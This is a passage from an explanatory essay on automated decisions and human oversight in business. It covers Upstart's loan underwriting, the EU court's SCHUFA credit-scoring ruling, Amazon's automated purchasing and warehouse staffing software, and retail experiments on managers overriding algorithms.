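Between 2021 and 2024, the number of loans that involved Upstart's staff fell 85%, from about 408,000 to about 63,000, while the number of fully automated loans fell 30%. The automated share has since levelled off, but lending has grown. Upstart counted about 1.5 million loans in its 2025 annual report. If 91% of those were automated, staff dealt with about 135,000, more than twice as many as in 2024.

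The remaining 9% or so only roughly measures how many loans people review. It can include loans where an employee phoned to confirm an address but decided nothing. It leaves out work by a partner bank's employees, because the definition covers only involvement that Upstart requires. The measure also counts only loans that somebody received, so the automated share can rise without any change in the software. Suppose 100 applicants accept an offer and the software clears 80 of them without help. If the other 20 all complete the manual checks, the automated share is 80%. If half of them give up when staff ask for more documents, it is 80 out of 90, or 89%.

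Whether a borrower still deals with a person depends partly on the type of loan. In its 2023 annual report, Upstart said 80% of its small-dollar loans were automated in the last quarter of that year, compared with 89% of unsecured loans generally. Home equity lines of credit, which a borrower secures against a house, took an average of nine days to close, compared with more than five weeks across the industry. Secured loans presumably need more staff because someone has to establish who owns the house or car and what it is worth. But according to finanzen.at's *Upstart* (2026), a report on the November 2026 earnings call, Upstart improved its margins on secured loans by automating underwriting and spending less on manual review.

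One plausible reason to check an unsecured loan application manually is doubt about the applicant's identity. Upstart may have to buy back a loan in a case of verifiable identity theft, so it has a financial interest in resolving such doubts before it pays out.

### When repayments lag behind the economy

A model fitted to repayments made in good years will underestimate defaults when the economy worsens. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and its model predicts that 6% will default. The true rate rises to 9%, but the missed payments take six months to appear in the records. By then the lender has made another 6,000 loans, priced to allow for 360 defaults when 540 will occur. A clerk who compared each loan with the model's estimate would have found nothing wrong, because every loan looked normal on the day it was approved.

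Upstart tries to correct for this with a separate estimate of the state of the economy. Upstart (2026) publishes a simplified version, the Upstart Macro Index, which estimates how far economic conditions have raised losses on its personal loans. A reading of 1 means a normal economy. The index has been above 1 since early 2022, peaked at 1.68 in 2024, and stood at 1.53 on 3 November 2026. The company regularly recalibrates its underwriting model to its latest estimate of the economy.

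Recalibration can change who gets a loan without any change in a bank's policy. Suppose a bank accepts applicants whose predicted chance of default is below 8%. An applicant with a 6% chance in a normal economy qualifies. If Upstart scales the estimate up by the current index, that applicant's chance becomes about 9.2%, and the bank rejects them. Only people with a normal risk below about 5.2% still qualify. Upstart's staff have changed the number that the bank compares with its limit, and this affects far more applicants than any review of a single file.

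The correction also has a lag, since Upstart derives the index from its own loan data. In its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing with the American securities regulator, Upstart forecast that ordinary personal loans made from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and in the fourth quarter of 2024, would fall short of their target returns. It had made all of these loans more than a year after its index first rose above 1. One explanation is that Upstart had allowed for a bad economy but conditions then became even worse, which fits with the index peaking in 2024.

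Upstart's platform also produced 47% fewer loans in 2024 than in 2021. Higher expected losses can reduce lending because the model rejects more applicants, those it accepts are offered more expensive loans and may decline them, and investors become less willing to supply money. The loan totals do not show how much each of these causes contributed.

### Who holds which lever

The partner banks are the lenders of record. In a comment to regulators on partnerships between banks and technology companies, Upstart explained that only consumers who meet a bank's pre-set characteristics are eligible for that bank's programme. Upstart's model then refines the estimate of risk and the price for each person to meet the bank's targets for credit performance and returns. The model also assigns the maximum amount that an applicant can borrow, according to a letter from the American consumer-finance regulator,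 the CFPB (2020).

Some of these banks own the loans only briefly, because Upstart has agreed to buy them after a holding period of three days or longer. These commitments came to $148.8 million at the end of June 2026. A bank that will soon sell a loan has much less reason to consider whether the borrower can still pay in the third year.

Investors supply much of the money for Upstart's loans. More than half of the company's funding in 2024 came from committed capital and other co-investment partnerships. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Upstart (2025) reported that 30 investors took part in one sale of securities backed by its loans, seven of them for the first time. Investors see how large pools of loans perform and decide whether to fund more. They can stop the whole system by withholding money, and Upstart lists access to sufficient loan funding among its business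 risks. But they cannot correct an individual unfair refusal and have no financial reason to look for one.

| Party | What it decides | What it loses when a decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Upstart | The model, its variables and its adjustment for the economy | The cost of buying back certain loans, and losses on loans it keeps |
| Partner bank | Who is eligible, its credit policy and its return targets | Losses on loans it keeps |
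| Investor | Whether to fund more loans, and for what return | Losses on loans it holds |
| Applicant | Whether to accept an offer | Credit refused wrongly or priced too high |

Upstart's agreements can require it to repurchase a loan or compensate the holder for identity theft, a false statement about the loan when Upstart sold it, a breach of contract or a violation of lending law. These grounds do not include ordinary default, so if the model rates a borrower too favourably and everyone has followed the rules, whoever holds the loan bears the loss. Upstart paid $22.6 million under these obligations in the second quarter of 2026, when banks and investors held about $17 billion of its loans.

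In July 2022, shareholders filed a lawsuit claiming that Upstart and its executives had made misleading statements about the business and its prospects. In March 2025, a judge allowed the case to proceed as a class action. Upstart maintains that the remaining claims have no merit.

Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender*, reported that Upstart wants its own national bank to replace its partner banks as the "primary originator" of its loans, while loan buyers keep their role. Upstart hopes to open the bank in early 2027. If regulators grant the charter, the company will hold formal authority over many of the loans that its model already shapes. That would make it easier to identify who made a decision, but borrowers would lose the check that a separate bank's credit policy could provide.

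### Letting lenders adjust the machine's decision

Lenders might make better decisions if they could change a model's recommendations. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested this with a randomised experiment in trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods to a business and lets it pay later. The lenders were 428 suppliers that used the Credit2B scoring service and had close to 500,000 borrowers between them. The 2019 working paper, *Machine + Man*, gives the design and results in detail.

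Credit2B's neural network learned from payment records to predict whether a business would pay late or on time. It turned the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line. Most of the lenders used this recommendation in their paperwork when they approved credit. Some had to follow it, and others needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders received an on-screen slider, set to the recommended line, which they could move to reflect what they knew about the customer. The adjusted figure appeared in the credit report, so it satisfied the paperwork requirements. The slider made overriding the recommendation much easier but gave lenders no new information.

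Lenders with the slider increased their deviations from the recommendations by 18% more than the control group did. They moved credit among their customers, making many small cuts and fewer large increases, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, they achieved a 13% larger reduction in late payment than the control group, and the average credit score of their portfolios rose by two to three points more.

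The gains came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For listed companies and private ones with social media accounts, the control group did just as well. When several suppliers competed for the same customer, payment performance was worse with the slider. Orders rose much more for lenders with the slider than for the control group, although the estimate is imprecise, so these lenders may have accepted more risk to win business. If so, they were weighing future sales as well as late payment, while Credit2B had trained the model to predict only late payment.

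The evidence has limits beyond its short follow-up. Credit2B did not save the slider movements, so the researchers inferred them from the amounts lenders extended. They did not preregister their subgroup comparisons, though they later used a machine-learning method to check which groups mattered. One of them sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Trade credit also differs from a personal loan because a supplier deals with its customers repeatedly and may hear that one has lost its biggest buyer. An Upstart employee who knows an applicant only from a form is less likely to learn such things.

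*Rise of the Machines*, a later study by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, used random assignment to compare algorithmic and human underwriting of car loans at a large American lender. Machine-underwritten loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates. The experiment covered 2 million applications in 40 states, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*. People and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex loans, human performance declined sharply and the machine's stayed fairly stable.

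This creates a problem for any organisation that sends its hardest cases to people. Suppose a review costs 1% of the loss from an error, and a lender has measured its staff's error rate on easy loans at 2%. If it applies that rate to all loans, it will send a loan to a person whenever the machine's chance of error exceeds 3%. A difficult loan with a 10% chance of machine error then goes to a person. But if people err on 12% of such loans, the threshold should be 13%, and the machine should have decided. The difference between the groups also widened where human underwriters were more likely to have interests that conflicted with the lender's.

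The two experiments are compatible if human review helps when the reviewer knows something the model does not, and if a high risk score alone does not reliably show when that is the case. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a working paper by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), supports this reading. It examines small-business loans at a financial technology company where loan officers had the final say. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, such as an explanation of an unusual cash flow, and less when their incentives conflicted with the company's. Instructions to reviewers may also matter. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when their instructions encouraged them to question the recommendations.

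### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA sells credit scores to German companies, including banks. It scores people by assigning them to a group with similar characteristics and predicting that they will behave as that group has. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a person known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain its method and erase some of the data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ challenged that refusal at the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice in October 2021.

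The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. People subject to these decisions normally have safeguards, such as the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

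Neither company seemed to come under the rule. SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied information, and the lender could argue that its decision was not solely automated because an employee had made it. The lender also couldn't explain the score, because SCHUFA kept the method secret.

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided on 7 December 2023, the CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It read "decision" broadly, to include calculating a probability. The calculation was automated because it was a form of profiling. As for the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is low. The Court concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it establishes a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide*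 (2023), this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22.

The ruling puts responsibility on the company that has the information. The lawyer Ruth Boardman explained in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that both the credit agency and the lender must now comply with Article 22. The agency needs one of the permitted grounds for its scoring and must be able to explain the logic and provide the safeguards. Upstart's loans are American and outside this law, but a European company with the same role would have similar duties, even if a bank's name were on the contract.

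Under the Court's test, it also matters who decides in practice, not just who has formal authority. If a bank requires an employee to approve every refusal but she almost always follows the score, the bank still draws strongly on it. How often she overrides the score is therefore evidence of who made the decision. The Court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants is probably covered, but one that refuses 60 of them after looking at their income and savings is harder to classify.

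### After the ruling, and the lenders' case against it

The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which covers credit scoring, could authorise SCHUFA's scores, as the law firm Michalsons notes. A national law can do so only within limits, and the lawyer Thomas Helbing points out in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* that member states may not settle in advance the balance between the interests of the company and those of the individual. In 2024 the German government proposed a replacement, Section 37a, which would have barred the use of some kinds of data, including addresses, in scores, but parliament's term ended before it passed the bill.

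The Court of Justice returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in a case about the Austrian business of Dun & Bradstreet (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. An agency that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. SCHUFA had relied on trade secrecy in its reply to OQ, and after this judgment such a reply offers less protection.

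Lenders and agencies have reasonable objections to these duties. An agency's legal position now depends on how its clients use its scores. If one bank treats a score as final and another treats it as one factor among many, the same calculation is an automated decision in the first case and may not be in the second, and the agency may not know how each bank uses the score. It could require clients to report how often they override its scores, but this would add cost and give banks a reason to overstate how thorough their reviews are.

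They can also object that the agency is the wrong place for human intervention. SCHUFA's staff can correct a mistaken entry, but they haven't seen the applicant's payslips or heard why a payment was late. The lender's staff are better placed to use such information, and the studies of loan officers found that people add something by using it. The ruling leaves lenders with duties of their own, so the agency could correct its data and the lender could reconsider the application.

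The most serious objection is that a person may decide worse than the software. The car-loan experiment gives lenders some support, particularly for complicated applications. But it measured profits and defaults only on the loans the lender made, which leaves out applicants who would have repaid but were not given a loan, and the right to contest a decision exists largely for them.

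## Amazon: automated purchasing and warehouse staffing

European law lets a refused borrower ask for a human decision, but a supplier whose order shrinks because a retailer's software predicts weak sales has no comparable right. During the 2010s, Amazon began using software instead of staff to decide how much stock to buy, and its managers gradually stopped changing the software's orders. In 2026 it is testing software that recommends where warehouse employees should work, and managers have repeatedly overridden it. Amazon's planners concluded that the overrides prevent the company from finding out how good the software is.

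### Hands off the Wheel

Amazon used to buy from brands through vendor managers, who forecast sales, placed orders, and negotiated prices and promotions. Many were graduates of leading universities or came from traditional retailers and already knew the suppliers. Under a programme called "Hands off the Wheel", Amazon gave the forecasting, ordering and price negotiation to algorithms. The Bloomberg reporter Spencer Soper described the change in *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (Los Angeles Times, June 2018), based on interviews with current and former employees.

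At first, managers could easily override the software. If a brand told its vendor manager about a coming advertising campaign, which the software could not predict, she could raise the order. As the forecasts proved accurate, Amazon discouraged such changes and made managers justify them. In about 2016 the company also automated the terms of "lightning deals", its brief discount sales. Suppliers then logged into a portal that determined whether Amazon wanted the deal and how many units it would take.

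Requiring managers to justify overrides can discourage profitable ones. Suppose a manager is 70% sure that a campaign will sell an extra 300 units. Amazon gains $2,400 if she is right and loses $1,200 if she is wrong, so the larger order is worth $1,320 on average. The manager receives little of that gain, but she has to write the justification, and her name is on the decision if the units end up in a clearance sale. If she leaves the software's order alone and it proves too small, nobody is likely to ask her why. She therefore has good reasons not to use her formal authority over the order.

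Overrides can therefore become rare even when some of them would improve the result. Soper's sources mainly attributed their rarity at Amazon to the software's accuracy. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, called the software "a better model" and remembered colleagues who were glad to hand over their inventory spreadsheets. Soper's report includes no count of overrides and no comparison of the software's orders with managers' orders. Once managers stopped changing orders, Amazon also had fewer cases to compare.

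### How a buying system learns

The textbook version of the buying decision is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must choose in the morning how many newspapers to stock for the day. Suppose Amazon buys a pool toy for $12, sells it for $20 and clears any leftovers at $8. A missed sale costs $8 in lost profit and a leftover toy costs $4. An extra toy is worth buying as long as its chance of selling, times $8, exceeds its chance of being left over, times $4. The best order is the quantity Q at which

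P(demand ≤ Q) = 8/(8 + 4) = 2/3

If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, Q is about 113. Whoever decides which costs to count can change Q without changing the forecast.

| Costs that Amazon counts | Missed sale | Leftover | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profit and clearance loss | $8 | $4 | 113 |
| The same, plus $4 of storage for each leftover | $8 | $8 | 100 |
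| Its own costs, plus the supplier's $4 profit on each toy | $12 | $4 | 120 |

Real purchasing is harder than this, because stock carries over from week to week and deliveries arrive late. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) addresses a version in which Amazon orders at regular intervals, delivery times vary at random, high demand in one week tends to continue into the next, and customers leave if an item is out of stock. Amazon may also change its price to match a rival's after it has bought the goods. Researchers had considered the full problem intractable.

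Madeka and colleagues turned past data into a simulator. The training program replays a product's history while a neural network chooses the orders, and the simulator calculates the profit those orders would have earned. Because the simulator is differentiable, the program can also calculate how the profit would have changed if each order had been slightly larger or smaller, and it adjusts the network to increase profit. They call this procedure Direct Backprop.

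Suppose, for example, that the software always orders w times its forecast, that the forecast is 100 toys a week for three weeks, and that customers want 90, 130 and 110. Amazon clears any leftovers every Sunday. With w at 1, the software orders 100 a week. One more toy each week would have lost $4 in the first week and earned $8 in each of the others, a net gain of $12, so training raises w. At 1.1 the software orders 110, and one more toy would lose $4 in two of the weeks and earn $8 in the other, for no net gain, so training stops raising w. An order of 110 covers demand in two weeks out of three, as the newsvendor formula requires. A neural network has many adjustable numbers in place of w, and today's order can affect profits weeks later, but the procedure is the same.

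The replay assumes that customers would have wanted 130 toys in the second week whatever Amazon had ordered. One recorded week then shows how any order would have turned out, so the software need not try out bad orders on live customers. This assumption also explains the paper's proof that, for a subclass of inventory problems, this kind of learning reduces to supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples with known answers. The assumption is weaker when Amazon's own order changes events, for instance when a very large order overwhelms a small supplier and delays the delivery.

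Sales records omit the sales lost when a product runs out, a form of selective labels. If Amazon stocks 70 toys and they sell out on Wednesday, the record shows 70 sales, although customers may have wanted 100. A model that treats 70 as the demand will order about 70 again, sell out again and appear to have forecast correctly. An online shop can estimate the missing sales from the number of people who visit the product's page after it sells out.

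Madeka and colleagues reported that Direct Backprop outperformed newsvendor methods and trial-and-error learning in simulations and in real deployments. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Amazon, so their paper is the company's account of its own system. The paper also appeared four years after Soper's report, so the software that first replaced the vendor managers' judgement may have worked differently.

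In a later Amazon paper, *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) applied Direct Backprop to several classical problems, including managing perishable goods, choosing between two suppliers, and jointly deciding what to buy and what to remove from the warehouse. The software learns only from information a company would have had at the time. The researchers also built known features of good solutions into the network, partly to make its orders easier to interpret.

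The best-known feature of this kind is the base-stock rule, under which a shop chooses a target stock level and orders enough to return to it. If the target is 600 lamps and the shop has 450 in stock or on the way, it orders 150. A buyer can dispute a target of 600 much more easily than the decisions of a network that orders 37 lamps one week and 212 the next for no visible reason.

*DeepStock* (2026) applies the same idea at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where learned software was handling replenishment for every product on the company's consumer platform by October 2025. The paper reports that standard methods produced orders that were hard to interpret, and that building in the base-stock rule helped solve this. The software proposes an order for each product, but people may still change those orders.

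Researchers disagree about how much evidence preceded Alibaba's system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) holds that the earlier evidence was limited to benchmark problems, on which learned policies matched strong rules of thumb only after extensive tuning and often lost to specialised methods. This account omits the real deployments that Amazon reported in 2022. Both accounts could be right if Amazon's deployments were trials on part of its product range, but in either case the evidence that the systems work comes from the companies that run them.

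### Where the managers went, and what suppliers lost

By 2018 Amazon was merging its retail group, which included the vendor managers, with the team that ran its marketplace, where independent merchants sell directly to shoppers. Automated ordering was one cause, and the marketplace's stronger performance was another. Marketplace sales had overtaken the retail group's in 2015, and the marketplace had an operating margin of 10%, compared with 5% for retail, according to Soper's sources. At annual sales meetings, a retail category's team of 15 could report less growth than the one person representing the marketplace.

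Some executives left, others moved to new posts, and Amazon made a rare round of layoffs that year. The company said it was creating jobs overall and had more than 16,000 corporate vacancies. Several former retail employees went to work for the brands they had bought from. Kwon founded a company that helps fashion and beauty merchants sell on Amazon and similar sites, and Neil Ackerman, a former Amazon executive, managed the supply chain at Johnson & Johnson. Suppliers, who earlier could phone a vendor manager, now paid to learn how Amazon buys.

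A supplier with a contact at Amazon could explain that a magazine was about to feature its handbag, ask why an order had fallen or offer a lower price for a larger order. A supplier can report such news through a portal only if the portal's designers included a field for it. Suppliers also lost an advocate, because a vendor manager who wanted a brand to stay on good terms with Amazon had some reason to consider the brand's lost sales, as in the last row of the table above. A system whose objective counts only Amazon's costs orders 113 toys instead of 120, and the supplier loses the profit on any extra toys that customers would have bought.

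Suppliers could also gain from the change. Those who moved to the marketplace set their own prices and wrote their own product descriptions, but they took on the risk of unsold stock. Small merchants got access to daily deals and advertising that Amazon had once reserved for its retail vendors.

### Moving workers every three minutes

Amazon had tried automated staffing before the current dispute. In the spring of 2019 it told managers at BFI4, a warehouse near Seattle, to rely on staffing recommendations that a program called AutoFlow updated every 15 minutes. According to BloombergQuint, an early version had recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another. Managers could override AutoFlow if they saw something go wrong, but Amazon mostly told them to leave it alone so that it could learn from its mistakes. Shobe, who headed the shipping department, believed his team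 would have done better than the software, which at first overreacted to modest shifts in demand.

In June and July 2026, Business Insider reported on a newer group of systems, drawing on internal documents and Slack messages. DOPLERS calculates how many people each part of a warehouse needs. Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving workers from overstaffed stations to busier ones. Right Link Station automatically records when support staff check in. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that staffing checks happen about every three minutes. The software makes recommendations at that interval, but Amazon may retrain it far less often.

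The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the dollar figure appears to be the hours multiplied by the hourly cost of employing someone. If so, it leaves out any cost of late packages or tired workers. Amazon called the numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models. Much of the expected saving concerns the employees who load packages into carts and containers, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish account of the June article. Amazon's internal reviews had found that warehouses lost many hours when people stood at stations that had temporarily run out of work.

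Accounts of the planned scale differ. Dagens PS reported that Amazon intended to install the technology at all its robotic fulfilment centres in North America during 2026. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the July article, described a plan for dozens of North American sites. Amazon says it is testing the tools at a small number of US warehouses and that wider plans may change.

### Why managers overrode the software

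Managers ignored recommendations, asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls and found other ways to avoid them. They most often objected that the software lacked information they had on the warehouse floor. Some said it recommended cuts after a brief fall in package volume. Others complained that it pulled people away from urgent work, stopped managers from reassigning idle employees, or left workers unable to take a new task while the systems synchronised. One manager blamed it for packages that kept circulating through the building when staff should have processed them the first time.

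The complaint about brief slowdowns is plausible. Suppose 200 packages an hour reach a station and each worker handles 60, so the station needs four people. In three minutes 10 packages arrive on average, but chance alone often makes it 7 or 13. Scaled up to an hour, that is 140 or 260 packages, so the station would seem to need three workers or five. Over 15 minutes the usual range is about 43 to 57 packages, which would put the need at three or four workers. Software that relied only on the last three minutes would keep sending people back and forth. Amazon's software also uses forecasts, which should reduce the problem, though each mistaken move still wastes the time people spend walking between stations.

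Another objection concerned differences between workers. A manager asked on Slack whether the software understood that "6 foot three Henry" was better at chasing packages than a small woman of 67. The software lacked this knowledge, but a company might not want it to have it, because a system that assigned tasks by age and body size could break employment law. A manager who assigns tasks this way in her head may break the same law without leaving a record.

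According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, managers resisted recommendations most when following them would leave their own area short of people and threaten its productivity. A manager who keeps two spare workers protects her figures at the expense of a busier part of the building. Amazon's documents described overstaffing and "hidden" hours, which managers concealed by editing time records. False time records are a particular problem for software that learns from outcomes, because they make overstaffed shifts look efficient.

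Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, a manager asked for it to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to suspend it. The Slack messages don't show how often managers were right, and Amazon has not published what happened on the shifts involved.

### The argument that overrides prevent measurement

According to IT之家 and HuffPost's *'Apágalo ahora y te lo explico'*, one of the planning documents argues that Amazon cannot properly measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. If the software recommends moving two people and a manager keeps them where they are, Amazon sees the result of the manager's choice but never learns what would have happened if they had moved.

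The gap matters because managers do not override at random. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations. Managers follow 70, which save an average of 10 minutes of labour each, and override 30. The records would be identical whether those 30 would have wasted time or saved it. If managers overrode them because they could see a rush coming, and following them would have wasted 20 minutes each, the software's true average saving across all 100 is 1 minute. If managers were protecting spare staff, and the moves would have saved 20 minutes each, the average is 13 minutes.

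So the planners were right that ordinary records cannot settle the dispute. Overrides also slow the software's learning from outcomes. If managers always override it when it reacts to a brief lull, the records never include the bad results its recommendation would have caused, and retraining on them may not correct the fault. Amazon's instruction to leave AutoFlow alone at BFI4 follows from this reasoning.

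The argument applies to only some kinds of accuracy, however. Amazon can check a forecast of the next hour's packages against the packages that arrive, whether or not managers follow the staffing advice. It can also compare the predicted and actual times workers take to change stations. But it can measure the value of a recommended move only if someone makes that move.

In purchasing, Amazon can calculate whether a manager's override saved money. Suppose the software recommends 500 toys, a manager orders 800 and customers want 620. The recommended order would have missed 120 sales at $8 each, losing $960. The manager's order left 180 unsold toys at $4 each, costing $720, so her override saved $240. The comparison fails only when she orders fewer than the software recommended and the toys sell out, because Amazon then doesn't know how many more customers wanted. In a warehouse, moving one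 person changes the queues at several stations, so Amazon cannot simply recalculate the shift with a different decision.

Requiring managers to follow all 100 recommendations would leave the opposite gap, because Amazon would see all of the software's results but not what the managers would have done instead. A shift that used 500 hours of labour might have used 480 or 520 if the managers had decided. Amazon would therefore not know whether the software had done better than the managers, which is the question in dispute.

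### Comparisons that would settle it

Amazon could choose at random which warehouses enforce the recommendations and which only offer them, then compare hours worked per package, late packages and injuries. With dozens of sites, however, it might miss a modest effect. A common rule of thumb for the number of sites needed in each group is

n ≈ 16s²/d²

where s is the standard deviation between sites and d is the difference the company wants an 80% chance of detecting. If labour hours per package vary between similar warehouses by 5% and enforcement saves 2%, Amazon needs 100 sites in each group. With 20 in each, it could reliably detect only a saving of about 4.5%.

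Randomly switching enforcement on and off from shift to shift would provide many more comparisons. If each of 20 warehouses ran 30 shifts with enforcement and 30 without, the trial would cover 1,200 shifts. Even if hours per package varied by 8% between shifts, it could detect a difference of about 1.3%. The real precision would be lower because shifts in the same building resemble each other and backlogs carry over from one shift to the next. Excluding a few shifts between the two conditions from the analysis would reduce the effect of backlogs.

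Amazon could also randomise the overrides themselves. When a manager entered a change, the software's recommendation would stand in one case out of ten, drawn at random, and the manager's change would go through in the rest. Comparing the two groups would show how much managers' changes help or hurt. The method works poorly when one move affects many stations, and it would need an exception for anything a manager considered unsafe. It would, however, isolate the decisions on which managers and the software disagree, whereas a general trial of enforcement mixes them with the many on which they agree.

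Each of these designs enforces the recommendations for a limited time or in a limited number of cases. The plan in the documents went further. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one document as stating, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." The need to measure the software justifies a trial whose result could go either way, but not choosing permanent enforcement before the results are in.

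The planners had a second reason. They had found that good recommendations alone did not change managers' habits, and Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that the company planned built-in guardrails and a target of fewer manual interventions. This reasoning is sound if the software is better than the managers, but a target for fewer overrides rewards removing good ones as much as bad ones. If managers override 40 recommendations a week and 25 of those changes help, Amazon could meet a target of 20 by discouraging mostly the useful ones, since managers who evade the system for their own benefit may be the hardest to discourage.

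### Who decides, and who answers

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the outlet's July article was wrong. It said the tools give managers better information and do not replace their judgement, and that managers still make the final staffing decisions. It also said the quotations came from an early planning document and that the Slack channel was a place where a few managers gave feedback on a pilot. Amazon is still refining the software's logic.

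Amazon does abandon warehouse projects, including Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented it in October 2025, and Amazon had stopped using it in its operations by February 2026. In the same announcement, Amazon described Project Eluna, an AI system for warehouse operators, as an aid to better-informed decisions, and it describes the staffing tools the same way. A pilot in which managers can refuse every move keeps a human in the loop, but Amazon can run such a pilot and still plan the later stage described in the documents, in which the system would restrict how far managers could depart from its recommendations. If it recommended 50 people and allowed a 10% deviation, a manager who wanted 60 could have 55.

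The engineers and planners who set that limit would then hold much of the real authority over staffing. They also choose the objective, which the documents express largely in hours saved. By that measure, a packer's idle minute is waste, although it may be the packer's only rest between two busy periods. Public accounts report what managers and planners said about the software, but not the views of the workers it moves.

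Shopifreaks observed that Amazon was asking managers to trust the software's decisions while still holding them accountable for the results. A manager who misses a target after overriding a recommendation has to explain why, and one who misses it after following a bad recommendation may have to do the same. This is a difficult but familiar part of management as long as she can reject recommendations. If Amazon enforced them, she would be accountable for staffing levels she had not set, unless Amazon also changed how it judges her. In August, BGR still described the stricter controls as a plan.

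## Retail field experiments: what happens when managers can overrule the algorithm

Amazon's planners wanted to enforce their staffing software's recommendations partly so that they could measure its accuracy. Some other retailers have tested their software while still letting managers override it. They ignored the overrides for randomly chosen products or stores, then compared profits with and without the overrides.

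### Keeping car parts that the software would drop

A car-parts store has to guess which parts its customers will need. One retailer supplies nearly half a million different parts, but its average store can stock only about 25,000, according to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. Customers whose cars won't start go elsewhere if the part isn't in stock.

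Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a chain whose software flagged weak products for removal from particular stores. The software forecast demand from local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history. The chain's merchants (its buyers) could keep a flagged product and did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

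The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products. If the software flagged a wiper motor in 100 stores, for example, the company removed it from a random 15 of them and let the merchant decide whether to remove it from the other 85. Overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average. They raised profit by more than 23% on products new to the market but lowered it on mature and declining products, which were the great majority.

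Merchants could get information about new parts that the software lacked. While a car is under warranty, its owner has it repaired at a dealership, which buys parts directly from the manufacturer. The retailer therefore has almost no sales record for those parts, but the manufacturer knows which ones dealers are ordering. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers exchange such information all the time. For a ten-year-old model of brake pad, the software has years of sales to learn from, so talking to the supplier adds little. Similarly, in the trade-credit experiment, lenders' adjustments helped most where the model had little information about the borrower.

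### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

Merchants did better in a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, which Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. For some products, merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. For a comparison group of products, the algorithm used the original forecast. Profit was 4.92% higher when merchants could adjust the forecast.

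An adjustment can make a forecast worse even when the merchant knows something useful. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 and the true figure is 140. A merchant who has heard that demand is rising and adds 30 cuts the error from 40 to 10, but one who adds 100 increases it to 60. If ε is the software's error and η is the merchant's change, the spread of errors after the change is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

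The merchant's change therefore helps only if it cancels more error than it adds, that is, if −2cov(ε, η) is greater than var(η). In the experiment, merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance and cancelled 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,769.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from new products, for which the average squared error fell from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products it fell only from 2.26 to 2.25, although merchants had changed the forecast for about four in five of them. Merchants added more profit on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, even though they improved forecast accuracy by similarly small amounts for both groups.

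One possible reason for the better result is that merchants supplied information and left the stock calculation to the software. The trials also differed in which overrides they allowed. In the earlier one, merchants could only keep products the software had marked for removal, whereas in the later one they could raise or lower a forecast. Neither trial compared the two kinds of override directly.

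### Zalando's discounts

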